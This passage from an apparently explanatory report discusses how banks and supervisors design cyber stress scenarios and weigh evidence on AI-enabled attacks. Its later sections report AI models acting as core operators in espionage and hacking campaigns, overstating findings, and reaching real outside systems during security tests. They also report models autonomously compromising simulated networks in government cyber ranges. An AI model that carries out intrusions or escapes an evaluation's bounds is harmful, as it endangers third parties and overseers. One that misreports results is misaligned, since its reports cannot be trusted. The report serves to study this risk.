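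The firm records the results in a written self-assessment that its board must approve. The PRA expects this to include the scenarios used, the assumptions behind them, and the scenarios in which the firm could not stay within its tolerances. The firm also has to set out how and when it will fix the weaknesses. The FCA expects firms to fund these fixes fully and repeat the scenario test to confirm that they worked. The PRA expects firms to use harsher scenarios as their resilience improves.

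### What supervisors find

When the FCA reviewed self-assessments after the 2025 deadline, it found some firms stating that they could recover from any scenario, without evidence of sufficient testing. The regulator questioned whether the boards that approved these documents had the assurance they needed, according to Covington's *UK operational resilience rules* (2026). A firm that had raised the severity of its tests until its service failed would probably not have made this claim, which suggests that these firms' tests were too mild or were never run.

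HFW's *FCA publishes insights and observations on operational resilience a year on* reports that stronger firms widened their range of scenarios each year, tested some that would breach their tolerances, and recorded why they had chosen each one. Those records let a board see what the firm left out.

Some firms' mapping concentrated on technology and neglected people, buildings and suppliers. A firm that maps only its computers is likely to write scenarios in which computers fail but everyone who repairs them is available. HFW notes that the FCA praised firms for assessing whether too many staff worked in a single location.

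In its earlier review, the FCA found that some firms had also left services off their lists of important ones because they assumed customers could go elsewhere during an outage. Customers might be able to do so if only one firm fails, but an attack on a common dependency (a supplier, program or utility that many firms rely on) may disrupt competitors too.

The earlier review also found little evidence that firms had tested their response plans, the measures that keep customers served while engineers restore the systems. Most relied on recovery alone. Restoring a system does not usually end the disruption, because the firm still has to process the work that piled up. The FCA notes that firms therefore commonly set their recovery targets well inside their impact tolerances. But if the attack also damages the recovery systems, a firm without a tested response plan has nothing to offer its customers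 while it waits.

Back-ups are the other common weak point. In October 2025 the Bank of England, PRA and FCA published a paper on back-ups, *Effective practices* (2025). *Bolstering resilience* (Aslam, 2025) summarises the practices, which the authorities observed in the self-assessments of systemic firms and market infrastructures. These firms simulate destructive attacks by highly capable attackers, and recognise that a severe attack may disrupt several sites and destroy both systems and back-ups.

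Several of the practices make sense only if a firm assumes it has lost its ordinary back-ups. Firms are investing in copies that nobody can alter or delete. They test whether they can rebuild a whole system from scratch in a clean environment, and many maintain a separate third site that the same attack would be unlikely to reach. Because restoring large volumes of data takes a long time, some have chosen which critical data to recover first. A smaller firm can use these practices as a rough check on its own scenarios. If its worst case leaves the back-ups intact, it is preparing for a milder scenario than the largest firms are.

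Lewis (2025) reports in *Regulators publish guidance on cyber response and recovery* that the authorities suggested boards discuss whether their firm has correctly calibrated its scenarios for cyber disruption. This is a useful question, but a board would need to know what other firms test to judge the answer. Firms rarely publish their scenarios, so it is mostly supervisors and industry groups who know this.

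Suppliers may be the hardest part. Aslam reports that firms often can't fully see how resilient their suppliers are to cyberattacks, and that assurance can diminish further down the supply chain. The FCA found that over 40% of the cyber incidents reported in 2025 involved a third party, according to City AM's *FCA tightens cyber reporting rules as UK firms face rising risk*. A scenario in which every supplier performs as promised therefore omits one of the most likely ways for a service to fail.

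These findings show which mistakes supervisors see, but not how common they are. The FCA drew its examples from firms' own accounts and attributed them to "some" firms. It also saw good progress overall, and accepted that many firms would find it hard to stay within their tolerances in a severe cyberattack or a significant supplier outage. Admitting that difficulty is more informative than claiming to be able to recover from everything.

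### What authorities asked about AI in 2026

In a joint statement on frontier AI in May 2026, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury judged that current models' cyber capabilities already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, at much greater speed and lower cost. They told firms to find and repair vulnerabilities faster, prepare for large numbers of them at once, and consider automated defences.

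The statement does not mention test scenarios. On response and recovery, the authorities referred firms to the October 2025 practices, and a closing note explains that they did not intend to introduce new expectations. The statement therefore did not formally change a bank's duty to test itself. But the duty may well have become harder to meet, because which scenarios are plausible depends on what attackers can do. The FCA had made a similar point in March, when it warned that scenarios that once seemed implausible "may now be more likely".

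In a circular in June, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority reminded banks to review their defences, assuming that frontier AI enables attacks at machine scale and speed. It also encouraged them to include AI-driven cyber scenarios in their resilience programmes, and recognised that breaches may become more likely. It is the only authority in Crisanto and colleagues' review that they describe as asking for AI scenarios by name. It is also working with the industry on a new framework for testing how banks respond and recover.

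The other requests were mostly about preparation and speed. In voluntary guidance published in June, the Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group anticipated that the time available to repair vulnerabilities would shrink from weeks to days and sometimes hours. A rushed repair can take a service down, and the UK authorities asked firms in their statement to manage that risk too.

The ECB's letter to bank chief executives treated frontier AI as a strategic challenge for the whole firm. The ECB separately asked banks to update their resilience plans for a greater likelihood of severe disruption. Banks could hardly do so without revisiting their scenarios, although Crisanto and colleagues describe the request as being about the plans. Canada's banking supervisor wanted boards to receive timely information on how faster threats could affect prevention, detection, response and recovery. In Australia,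 APRA raised a broader set of dangers, including dependence on a few AI providers and the possibility that a foreign government's decision could cut off access to them.

Crisanto and colleagues see these responses as converging. Authorities are reinforcing their existing frameworks and expect firms to carry out established practices faster and more intensively. This advice is clear enough for patching software, where a firm can measure how long it takes and try to halve the time, but it is less helpful for choosing scenarios. A bank that follows the old procedure faster will run more tests, but it must still decide whether an AI-enabled attack should last longer, reach more systems or leave less time to react than the attack it tested last year.

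### Small firms and their suppliers

Smaller firms that only the FCA supervises are mostly outside the UK operational resilience rules, although Covington notes that the FCA suggests they consider its examples of good and poor practice. For firms that the rules do cover, the PRA adjusts its expectations to size. A smaller bank will probably have fewer important business services, can document its mapping more simply and can test against scenarios proportionate to the firm.

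The PRA makes no such allowance for outsourcing. A firm must be able to stay within its tolerance whether or not a supplier delivers the service, and it is responsible if the supplier's failure takes it over the limit. This is a demanding standard for a small bank that runs almost entirely on other companies' systems, because it may not be able to inspect those systems, let alone switch them off for a test.

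A bank may ask its supplier for a map of the service, but the PRA does not require this where other forms of assurance work well and are more proportionate. The FCA allows the supplier to run the test itself, as long as the firm satisfies itself that the methods and scenarios are suitable. The firm therefore still needs someone who can judge whether a scenario is demanding enough.

For cases in which a firm cannot get enough assurance, Aslam lists alternatives that larger firms are pursuing:

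- requiring the supplier to build its own resilience;
- switching to another supplier or to the firm's own systems;
- setting up manual workarounds that staff can sustain;
- building the ability to restore the service after the supplier loses its data.

A small customer has little power over a global cloud company and may not be able to afford a second system. For many small firms, the most realistic option is manual workarounds, which they can test without the supplier's help. The authorities acknowledged that their examples came mainly from large, complex firms but thought the principles would often apply more widely, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and PRA joint publication* (2025).

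Small firms can also start from scenarios that others have written, such as the shared set the Investment Association has produced for its members. This saves work and may alert a firm to dangers it had not considered. But a firm that adopts a shared scenario unchanged may not meet the FCA's requirement that scenarios be relevant to its own business. In an earlier guide to scenario testing, the Investment Association (2021) invited members to tailor its suggestions to their own circumstances.

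Other authorities reduce the burden in different ways. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation* (2024) sets a simplified regime for some small EU firms, which must test their back-up and restore procedures at least once a year. This is a sensible minimum, since the outcome of many of the harsher scenarios depends on whether the back-ups work. In Australia, firms complained that APRA's draft guidance had left them unsure what they had to do about scenario testing. In its *Response to submissions*, APRA simplified the guidance and gave smaller firms another 12 months to meet the requirements on business continuity and scenario analysis. The extension ended in July 2026, by which time APRA was already calling on the industry to respond more urgently to frontier AI.

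## Starting from the harm

A scenario designer can start by deciding what must not happen, such as payments stopping for longer than the economy can bear or a bank losing a dangerous share of its capital, and then look for events that could cause it. The first step doesn't require estimating a probability, which postpones the argument over whether the attack would ever happen. A board member can raise that objection however carefully the firm has mapped its services.

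### How the Bank of England set its tolerance

The Bank's tolerance for payments took about six years to reach its present form. The Bank of England's *FPC Summary and Record* (2023) recounts the steps. In 2017 the Financial Policy Committee called for clear baseline expectations of firms' cyber resilience. In 2018 it agreed that these should include impact tolerances for how quickly critical firms must restore vital services after a severe but plausible cyber incident. In March 2021 it set the end-of-day deadline for critical payments after a cyber incident.

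A deadline is a convenient limit because anyone can see whether a payment arrived on time. One day is also roughly the length of outage that worries central banks. Tronco (2026), in *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat*, reports on a December survey of 25 central banks. More than 70% thought that financial stability would be in serious danger if the biggest payment provider in their country went down for a full day, and 92% said that ways of paying offline were unavailable or limited. These are opinions, and one of the survey's two publishers, Giesecke+Devrient, sells payment technology. Even so, the central banks could judge the threat without considering what had caused the outage.

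The committee doubted a fixed deadline from the start. In 2021 it acknowledged that rushing to recover by the end of the day might sometimes do more harm than missing the deadline, and it planned to use cyber stress tests to find out. The 2022 test showed that this can happen, because a bank that cannot trust its records may send money to the wrong people if it hurries. The test also raised the case of a bank that cannot meet the deadline because an infrastructure has failed.

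The committee also learned that missing the deadline need not be a disaster, because firms could limit the economic harm by other means. For retail payments, Breeden and Mackinnon gave emergency cash and larger overdrafts as examples. They wanted the industry to agree on common rules for such help, so that customers of different banks would not be confused about what they could get.

In March 2023 the committee therefore kept the deadline but added that, where meeting it would be harmful or impossible, firms should have planned, tested and invested enough to contain the damage until the service returns. The committee was concerned with damage through the same financial, operational and confidence channels that the ESRB had described. It also extended the tolerance from cyber incidents to all operational disruption.

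The revised tolerance is closer to what matters but harder to test. A supervisor can check whether payments arrived, but to judge whether emergency credit contained the damage, the supervisor has to estimate what would have happened without the credit. A firm might also be tempted to call recovery harmful when it is only difficult.

UK rules require firms to consider risks to consumers and to their own safety and soundness when they set their tolerances. Systemic firms must also consider financial stability, and the committee wants them to take its payments tolerance into account.

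At the same meeting, the committee set a numerical severe but plausible shock for liability-driven investment funds, which pension schemes use to match their future obligations. These funds had nearly caused a crisis in the government bond market in 2022. The committee recommended that they be able to withstand a rise in yields of at least 250 basis points, or 2.5 percentage points, after considering how much yields had moved in the past and how forced sales could amplify the stress. For payments, the committee had no comparable history of cyberattacks, and it specified the result to avoid instead.

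### Working backwards from a loss

In a 2026 reverse stress test on geopolitical risk, 110 banks received the loss and had to work out the scenario. The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* explains the method:

1. The ECB fixed the outcome. Each bank had to lose at least 300 basis points of its CET1 ratio, which compares its highest-quality capital with its assets, weighted by risk.
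2. Each bank chose the geopolitical events that were most relevant and material to it.
3. The bank traced how those events would affect its income and losses through financial markets, the real economy, or threats to safety and security, which include cyberattacks.
4. The bank made the shocks large enough for its modelled loss to reach the target.
5. The bank reported how the same scenario would affect its cash position and operations, and what its managers would do in response.

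Banks could assume that central banks would change interest rates, but not that governments would offer any support they had not already approved.

The ECB based its target of 300 basis points on past losses. It looked at EU banking sectors that had lost capital in a given year over the past 15 to 20 years, which included the global financial crisis and the euro area debt crisis. The median loss was around 225 to 250 basis points, so the ECB considered 300 conservative but not excessively severe. About 20% of the banks chose a higher target. The ECB avoided asking how likely any scenario was, but it still relied on past crises to decide how bad the outcome should be. A supervisor who wanted to set the length of a payments outage in the same way would have few past outages to draw on.

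The banks described very different scenarios that led to the same loss. About a quarter included a conflict in the Middle East, and others chose an escalation of the war in Ukraine, trade disruption between China and the US, or tension in the Taiwan Strait. The losses came mainly from borrowers failing to repay or from lower net interest income, the difference between what a bank earns on loans and what it pays for funding.

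The size of the shocks also varied a great deal. The ECB noted that a bank that needed a statistically implausible shock to lose 300 basis points might have a low risk profile, or its models might not respond enough to bad news. In an ordinary test, an implausible scenario is a design flaw, but here it was evidence about the bank. The ECB could follow up on possible weak model responses, which worried it more than the other explanation.

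The ECB had fixed only the capital loss, and banks assumed milder effects for everything else. Banks must hold enough liquid assets, meaning cash and securities they can sell quickly, to cover the payments they would expect to make over 30 days of stress. The median bank's coverage fell only from 186% to 163% over the year, far above the 100% minimum. Several banks projected no meaningful strain on their liquidity despite losing so much capital, although capital losses and liquidity strain have tended to occur together in past crises.

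Banks were also optimistic about their management actions. Suspending or cutting dividends was listed by 59% of them, and 40% planned to sell asset portfolios. The ECB pointed out that such measures become less effective when many banks try them at once. Even when banks cannot soften the scenario, they can overstate how well they would respond to it.

When the ECB asked banks which operational disruptions might accompany each scenario, 86 named cyberattacks and 57 put them first. Supplier failures were next, at 44. Of the 24 banks that left cyberattacks off this list, several had assumed attacks on critical infrastructure outside the bank and counted the effects elsewhere, mainly as loan losses. These answers are weak evidence of how likely such attacks are, since the ECB had asked for relevant scenarios rather than the most likely ones, and operational disruptions did not count towards the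 300 basis points. They are better evidence that banks expect a serious cyberattack to coincide with other trouble, which a cyber stress test set on an otherwise calm day leaves out.

When it announced the results, the ECB said the emphasis was on how well banks could analyse the effects of geopolitical risk on their business models. Weaknesses in a bank's analysis could still count against it in its annual review and so affect its capital requirement.

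### How a disruption becomes a crisis

The ECB gave banks a financial loss, which their models could handle. A cyber stress test instead begins with a service that has stopped working, and its designers have to explain how that could turn into a financial crisis. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework* lists several recent incidents, including the faulty CrowdStrike software update and the outage at Swift, a payment messaging service, both in July 2024, and the 2023 cyberattacks on ICBC Financial Services, a US broker-dealer, and ION, which provides derivatives clearing services. None of them caused a financial crisis, so designers also have to explain what would have made them worse.

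The usual account traces harm through operational, financial and confidence channels, and there are older examples of each. *Cyber Runs* (Duffie and Younger, 2019) describes how a software failure in 1985 left the Bank of New York unable to deliver large quantities of securities, so that the Federal Reserve had to lend it $23 billion. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some banks accumulated money because technical problems stopped them from sending payments. Others held more cash as a precaution because they were unsure what they would receive, so the usual sources of cash within the banking system dried up. In 2014, without any outage, depositors ran on Bulgaria's largest domestic bank after phishing emails suggested that it was short of cash, when people were already uneasy about the fate of another bank.

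Duffie and Younger are concerned about a "cyber run" by large institutional depositors. If an attack locks customers out of one bank, depositors at a second bank may suspect that the attackers have reached it too and withdraw their money while they can. Even depositors who think the second bank is safe have a reason to leave if others are leaving. In a traditional run, a long relationship with the bank makes customers more patient. That may help less here, because a company that has to pay its staff on Friday needs access to its money even if it trusts the bank's finances.

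Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) argue in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* that if the attacked bank cannot make payments, its depositors gain nothing by being first in the queue, which may weaken the run. But uncertainty about how far the attack has spread could still cause a run on parts of the bank that work normally. Test designers have to make an assumption about how depositors will behave, with hardly any precedents to go on.

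### The Bank of England's toolkit

The toolkit that Mackinnon and Benjamin published after the 2024 test is meant to help firms work through this chain for themselves. It has two parts. The first is a list of things that people could observe if an incident were starting to threaten financial stability:

| Channel | Where to look | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | Prices, trading volumes and regulatory ratios | Wider gaps between buying and selling prices, margin calls, volumes outside market norms |
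| Operational | Firms' services and shared infrastructure | A firm or its counterparties cannot provide a service, firms disconnect, or an infrastructure with no quick substitute fails |
| Confidence | Behaviour and expectations | Hoarding of cash, demands for more collateral, withdrawal from markets, expectations of a run |

In the second part, "route to financial instability", a firm arranges these impacts in the order it expects them to occur. The original event is the first step, and up to six more lead to instability. Specialists from the technology and business sides of the firm are meant to do the exercise together, because an engineer may know that a system will take three days to rebuild, while someone in the business may know that clients will run short of cash on the second day.

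Unlike a reverse stress test, which works backwards, the toolkit works forward from the event, but a firm using it still has to know what it is trying to prevent. For the 2024 scenario, Mackinnon and Benjamin identified the point at which market participants would start to leave the market or would no longer want to trade because they doubted that their trades would settle.

The toolkit does not give sizes for the harms it lists. The entry for a firm that cannot provide its service gives the length of the failure as "x duration". That may be unavoidable in a tool for many services, but a board and its supervisor are likely to argue about the value of x.

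A separate annex lists measures that could interrupt the chain, such as manual processing and lending to clients, alongside the obstacles to each. Firms can keep the public informed, but disinformation may interfere. A firm can also pause processing to stop errors from accumulating, but it has to know when the pause itself becomes a threat to financial stability, a barrier the annex lists but does not resolve.

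### Estimates of the damage

Three published estimates quantify parts of the chain. They measure different harms over different periods, so it doesn't make sense to rank them or add them together.

Eisenbach and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked what would happen if one of the five most active US banks could receive payments for a day but not send any. This could happen because Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, credits a bank's account even if the bank's own systems are down, so the bank keeps taking in money that others expected to get back. The researchers took every Fedwire payment made in 2018, removed those sent by one of the five banks on a given day, and recalculated how much money every other bank would have had left that evening.

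A bank counted as impaired if its balance fell below r̄ − 2σ, where r̄ is its average end-of-day balance over the previous 30 days and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the balance normally varies. Weighted by size, banks usually stay within about half a standard deviation of their average, so a drop this large would be very unusual. On average, 6% of institutions became impaired, including some very large banks, and together they held 38% of all bank assets, excluding the attacked bank. Depending on which of the five banks was hit, the impaired share of assets ranged from 22% to 55%.

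The researchers then varied the scenario:

- If banks stopped sending payments once their own shortfall for the day exceeded anything they had seen in 2018, the share of impaired banks hardly rose. But the payments that went unmade, apart from those of the attacked bank, were worth about three-quarters of a day's US GDP.
- If the attack disabled a technology provider shared by several large and medium-sized banks, 60% of banks by assets became impaired.
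- If the outage lasted five days, the average shortfall across the system grew from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion on the fifth.
- If the attackers picked the worst possible day for the bank they hit, the damage was about 63% greater than on an average day.

These results depend on the rule for impairment, which counts a bank as impaired when it is unusually short of cash, even if it is nowhere near failing. In the main scenario, other banks keep making payments as normal and the Federal Reserve does not step in. The researchers acknowledge that supervisors could reduce the harm by relaxing their liquidity expectations. The results also depend on how much money banks held at the Federal Reserve in 2018, and those holdings change from year to year. Money and Banking's *Cyber Risk, Financial Stability and the Payments System* recommends the study as a model for assessing such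 risks, but notes that this kind of work often needs transaction data that is not normally public. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check the study or repeat it for another country.

Duffie and Younger looked at how banks would cope if depositors ran. They studied 12 large US institutions that held more than $2.8 trillion in wholesale deposits, the kind that companies and financial firms make, in the third quarter of 2018. The institutions' liquid assets were worth 78% of those deposits. For an average bank among the largest, Duffie and Younger compared the cash it could raise with 30-day runs in which depositors withdrew 24%, 50% or 75% of the money. They took the 24% rate from the liquidity rules and chose the other two themselves.

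The bank survived the first two comfortably and ran moderately short in the third. Its liquid assets were worth around 80% of its wholesale deposits, more than even the worst run would take, so the shortfall must have come from timing. Depositors left mostly in the early days, and the bank could sell its bonds only as fast as the market would absorb them. It could close the gap by borrowing against the bonds instead, and the authors expected the Federal Reserve to lend freely. They assumed that bond sales would not push prices down, and called their assumptions about withdrawal speed "highly conjectural". They also warned that the outcome would be much worse if lenders refused even good collateral for fear of having their cash frozen. The paper discloses that Younger worked for JPMorgan Chase, one of the banks in the sample.

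Duffie and Younger's reassuring result is about whether banks would survive, not whether they could keep processing payments. Five banks originated more than 60% of payments through the Automated Clearing House, which handles over half of US non-cash payments, so one inaccessible bank could hold up wages and bills even if it had plenty of cash. Depositors who fled to money market funds would have safe savings but could not easily make payments from them. Duffie and Younger suggested a stand-by institution to process payments between important non-bank firms in an emergency. These banks would mostly have passed a test in which the supervisor chose insolvency as the outcome to avoid, but the same attack might have counted as a disaster if that outcome had been missed payments.

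The largest numbers come from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, which worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies on a "hypothetical but plausible" attack on a major payment system. CIR Magazine's *Lloyd's tool depicts systemic risk scenario born out of major cyber attack* describes an unprecedented, highly sophisticated attack that hits several financial organisations simultaneously. Lloyd's and the Centre estimated that the world economy would lose $3.5 trillion over five years, based on effects on GDP in 107 countries. Infosecurity Magazine reported that this figure is a weighted average of three levels of severity, with losses ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion.

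The average is so close to the bottom of that range that the most extreme version must have had less than a tenth of the weight. That may be reasonable, but someone chose the weights, and different ones would give a very different headline figure. Lloyd's also has a commercial interest, since its members sell insurance against cyberattacks. The estimate gives a sense of scale, but it depends too much on the weights and the assumed attack for a bank to use it to decide how long an outage to prepare for.

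### The causes still have to be chosen

Harm is a steadier starting point than attack methods because it does not change with each new AI model. Much of the spending on response is also useful whatever the cause. The Financial Policy Committee was able to extend its payments tolerance to all operational disruptions in one step because the tolerance describes a result.

Starting from the harm can also reveal causes that nobody had considered. Eisenbach and colleagues ran a reverse stress test to find the smallest group of minor banks that would impair at least one of the top five banks if they stopped sending payments. Among US banks with under $10 billion in assets, they found such a group on 23 of the 250 business days in 2018, and five banks were enough on half of those days. When they added small US branches of foreign banks, which handle many payments for their size, the number of days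 rose to 180. A designer who began with a list of likely attacks would probably have focused on the biggest banks and missed these smaller ones.

But the calculation covers only what would happen if those banks went down together, not how hard it would be to attack them all on the right day. The result also partly reflects days when a large bank's balance was already close to its threshold. Tronco reports that the ECB warned in November 2026 that advanced AI could increase the scale and speed of attacks. If AI systems make it easy to attack many small banks at once, this route to a crisis becomes much more credible, although the calculated damage would be the same.

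The cause can also affect the harm. Unlike a storm, an attack might be timed for the busiest payment day of the year. A confirmed attack makes other firms more likely to disconnect. A designer who specifies the harm without considering the cause may therefore underestimate how long the disruption would last and how many firms it would reach.

The question of likelihood is hardest to avoid when deciding how to spend money. Eisenbach and colleagues found that the same kind of impairment could result from an outage at one large bank, a shared technology provider or a handful of small banks. Larger cash balances at the biggest banks would help in all three cases, and they recommend these along with better cyber defences at small institutions. But stronger defences at small banks would not help if the provider failed, and closer oversight of the provider would protect small banks only from attacks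 that come through it. An authority that can afford only one of these two measures has to decide which attack is more likely, which requires evidence about what attackers can do and what they have tried.

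## What the evidence says about likelihood

Firms, insurers and governments have recorded cyberattacks for decades, and their records are the natural source for estimating how often severe attacks happen. A few public cases and a growing number of controlled tests provide some evidence on attacks run by AI. Nobody gathered this evidence to estimate how often an attack might disable many financial firms at once, so it bears on that question only indirectly.

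### The record of ordinary attacks

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reported in its April 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* that cyberattacks had roughly doubled since before the pandemic and that nearly a fifth of incidents had affected financial firms. These firms had reported almost $12 billion in direct losses since 2004, a modest sum for a global industry over two decades. The IMF also estimated that the size of extreme losses had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion, and warned that indirect costs such as reputational damage were much higher than direct ones. No cyber incident had yet caused a system-wide financial crisis.

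A few events account for much of the money lost to cyberattacks. Equifax, a US credit reporting company, paid more than $1 billion in penalties after a data breach in 2017. An analyst whose data included a case like that would estimate a far higher average loss than one whose data stopped a year earlier, although the danger was much the same in both years. For many risks, a few more years of data would give a reliable average, but the largest cyber losses are so much bigger than the rest that each new one can change the average a lot.

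The record of cyberattacks is also incomplete. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, uses figures that combine reports from law enforcement, forensic firms, insurers and others. Confirmed data breaches jumped in 2025, and the bulletin attributes a growing share of them to automated rather than human action. But it warns that the data contain more information about the type of incident than about the tools used, partly because attackers do not report on themselves. Firms also have reasons not to disclose incidents when the law does not require it. If the missing cases are mostly small, the record understates how often attacks happen and overstates what a typical one costs.

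Attackers also change their methods. Stolen credentials used to be the most common way into an organisation, but in Verizon's 2026 figures, which Crisanto and colleagues cite, unpatched software overtook them for the first time, accounting for 31% of breaches compared with 13% for stolen credentials. A bank that had planned its defences around the old pattern would have focused on a route that attackers were using less.

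Counts of software weaknesses are more up to date than counts of losses, and they are rising fast. Aldasoro and colleagues found that researchers and companies published about seven critical vulnerabilities a day in 2018–21, ten a day in 2022–25, and almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. Part of the rise reflects a larger software industry with more people looking for flaws. The figures also count discoveries, many of them by defenders, rather than attacks.

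A published weakness is dangerous mainly until someone fixes it. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities that the US cybersecurity agency listed as critical in 2025, down from 38% the year before. According to the Bank of England, Anthropic had used one model to identify 23,019 candidate weaknesses in open-source software by 22 May 2026, but had disclosed only 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers.

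Loss records also list incidents firm by firm, which seriously limits their use in a stress test. In the IMF note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue that the main danger to financial stability comes less from new types of attack than from scale. AI could help attackers exploit a flaw in a common dependency, such as a cloud service, at many institutions simultaneously. Even a complete list of thousands of separate breaches would be little help in estimating how often attackers might breach a hundred banks in the same week.

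### Cases in which AI did much of the work

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it assessed as Chinese state-sponsored had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign targeting roughly 30 organisations, including major technology companies and government agencies. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, describes the campaign in *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* as the first publicly documented state-backed campaign to rely on a frontier model as a core operator.

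In its own account, Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The model sometimes overstated its findings and produced login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its output. Financial institutions were among the targets.

Anthropic could observe the activity on its own service, so it is a good source on what the model did, but less so on what happened inside the target organisations. Its motives are also mixed. Crisanto and colleagues note that critics have accused the company of amplifying fear about a later model to draw attention to its products, although a report that spies had used its software successfully is unflattering.

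Another company, Gambit Security, reported the Mexican breaches, in which a lone attacker used two commercial AI systems against nine government agencies. Gambit estimates that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, executed 75% of the remote hacking activity. A basic subscription to Claude Code costs around $20 a month. The AI systems turned raw data from hundreds of servers into usable intelligence, which would normally take a team of analysts, and adapted attacks to unfamiliar systems in hours rather than days or weeks.

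The human role was larger in Mexico than in the espionage campaign, because the attacker directed the operation throughout. Gambit concluded that standard precautions, such as patching and separating networks, could have addressed many of the weaknesses. The case is therefore good evidence that AI can let one person do the work of several, but not that it can defeat an organisation that has implemented these precautions well.

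Both campaigns targeted information. Neither stopped a service or corrupted a payment system's records, which are the effects supervisors have chosen for their cyber stress tests. The campaigns are therefore much better evidence for the early part of a scenario, in which an intruder gets in quickly and moves around, than for a week without payments.

The public cases also give only a minimum count, because Anthropic can see attackers who use its service, but nobody has the same view of someone who downloads a model and runs it privately. The closest thing to data over time is Anthropic's study of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It classified 33% of the people behind them as medium or high risk in the first six months and 56% in the second, though some of the increase could have come from Anthropic getting better at spotting the more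 dangerous users.

Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in several cases in summer 2026, models got into real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means. In one of these cases, in July, an OpenAI agent under test reached an outside company's systems.

### Measuring capability by task length

Controlled tests avoid some of these problems because the testers know which model they used, how often it tried and how often it failed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes two relevant kinds of result, which measure how long a task a model can complete and how far it gets through a simulated network.

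AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the measure of task length:

1. AISI assembles a set of self-contained cybersecurity tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It timed real experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.
2. Each model attempts the tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.
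3. From the success rates, AISI estimates the length of task that the model would complete 80% of the time, which it calls the model's time horizon.
4. It fits a curve to the best models over time and calculates how long the horizon takes to double.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it could be expected to succeed four times out of five on similar tasks that would take an expert 16 minutes.

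If the horizon is H today and doubles every d months, it will be H × 2^(t/d) after t months. In November 2025 AISI estimated d at eight months, which would make the horizon almost three times as long after a year. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, which would make the horizon almost six times as long after a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI did not know whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

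The estimates in the series are least precise for the newest models. Only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. When a model solves every task, the result shows only the minimum it can do. Without the token limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

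Other researchers have found similar rates. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a research non-profit that measures software engineering in general. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which worked with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019. These studies use similar methods and test many of the same models, so they could share the same errors. Still, AISI's estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was removed from its series, which suggests that the trend up to February was fairly solid.

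A longer time horizon makes a more ambitious attack possible, but it has no fixed relation to the number of attacks. The tasks used to measure time horizons are also set up in advance, with a weakness to find and a clear sign of success, whereas a real attacker has to choose a target, get from one step to the next and recover when something goes wrong.

### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI tests those abilities together in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model has to work through a whole attack. "The Last Ones" requires it to take data from a company's protected database in 32 steps, and "Cooling Tower" requires it to disrupt a simulated power plant in seven larger steps. In both, the model starts with access to the network. Crisanto and colleagues cite estimates that a human expert would need 14–20 hours for the company network and about 15 for the power plant.

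A model first completed The Last Ones in April 2026. Zero Energy, for which AISI published results on 1 December, is much harder. It simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with a US security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. The network has no planted route for an attacker to find, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

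| Cyber range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

OpenAI made all three models that AISI tested on Zero Energy. An unrelated infrastructure problem prevented a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, only in late June. Anyone who tested the range with OpenAI's best model that summer would have concluded that a well-built network was safe from it.

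The models received only the goal of taking administrative control of the research part of the network. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. None of AISI's earlier ranges had produced this behaviour. The median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026).

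Twelve successes in 12 runs is a strong result, but the exact success rate is uncertain. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would succeed 12 times in a row about once in 20 attempts. A larger uncertainty is that all 12 runs took place on the same network. They show that the model could beat Zero Energy reliably, but it might do better or worse on a network built by different people.

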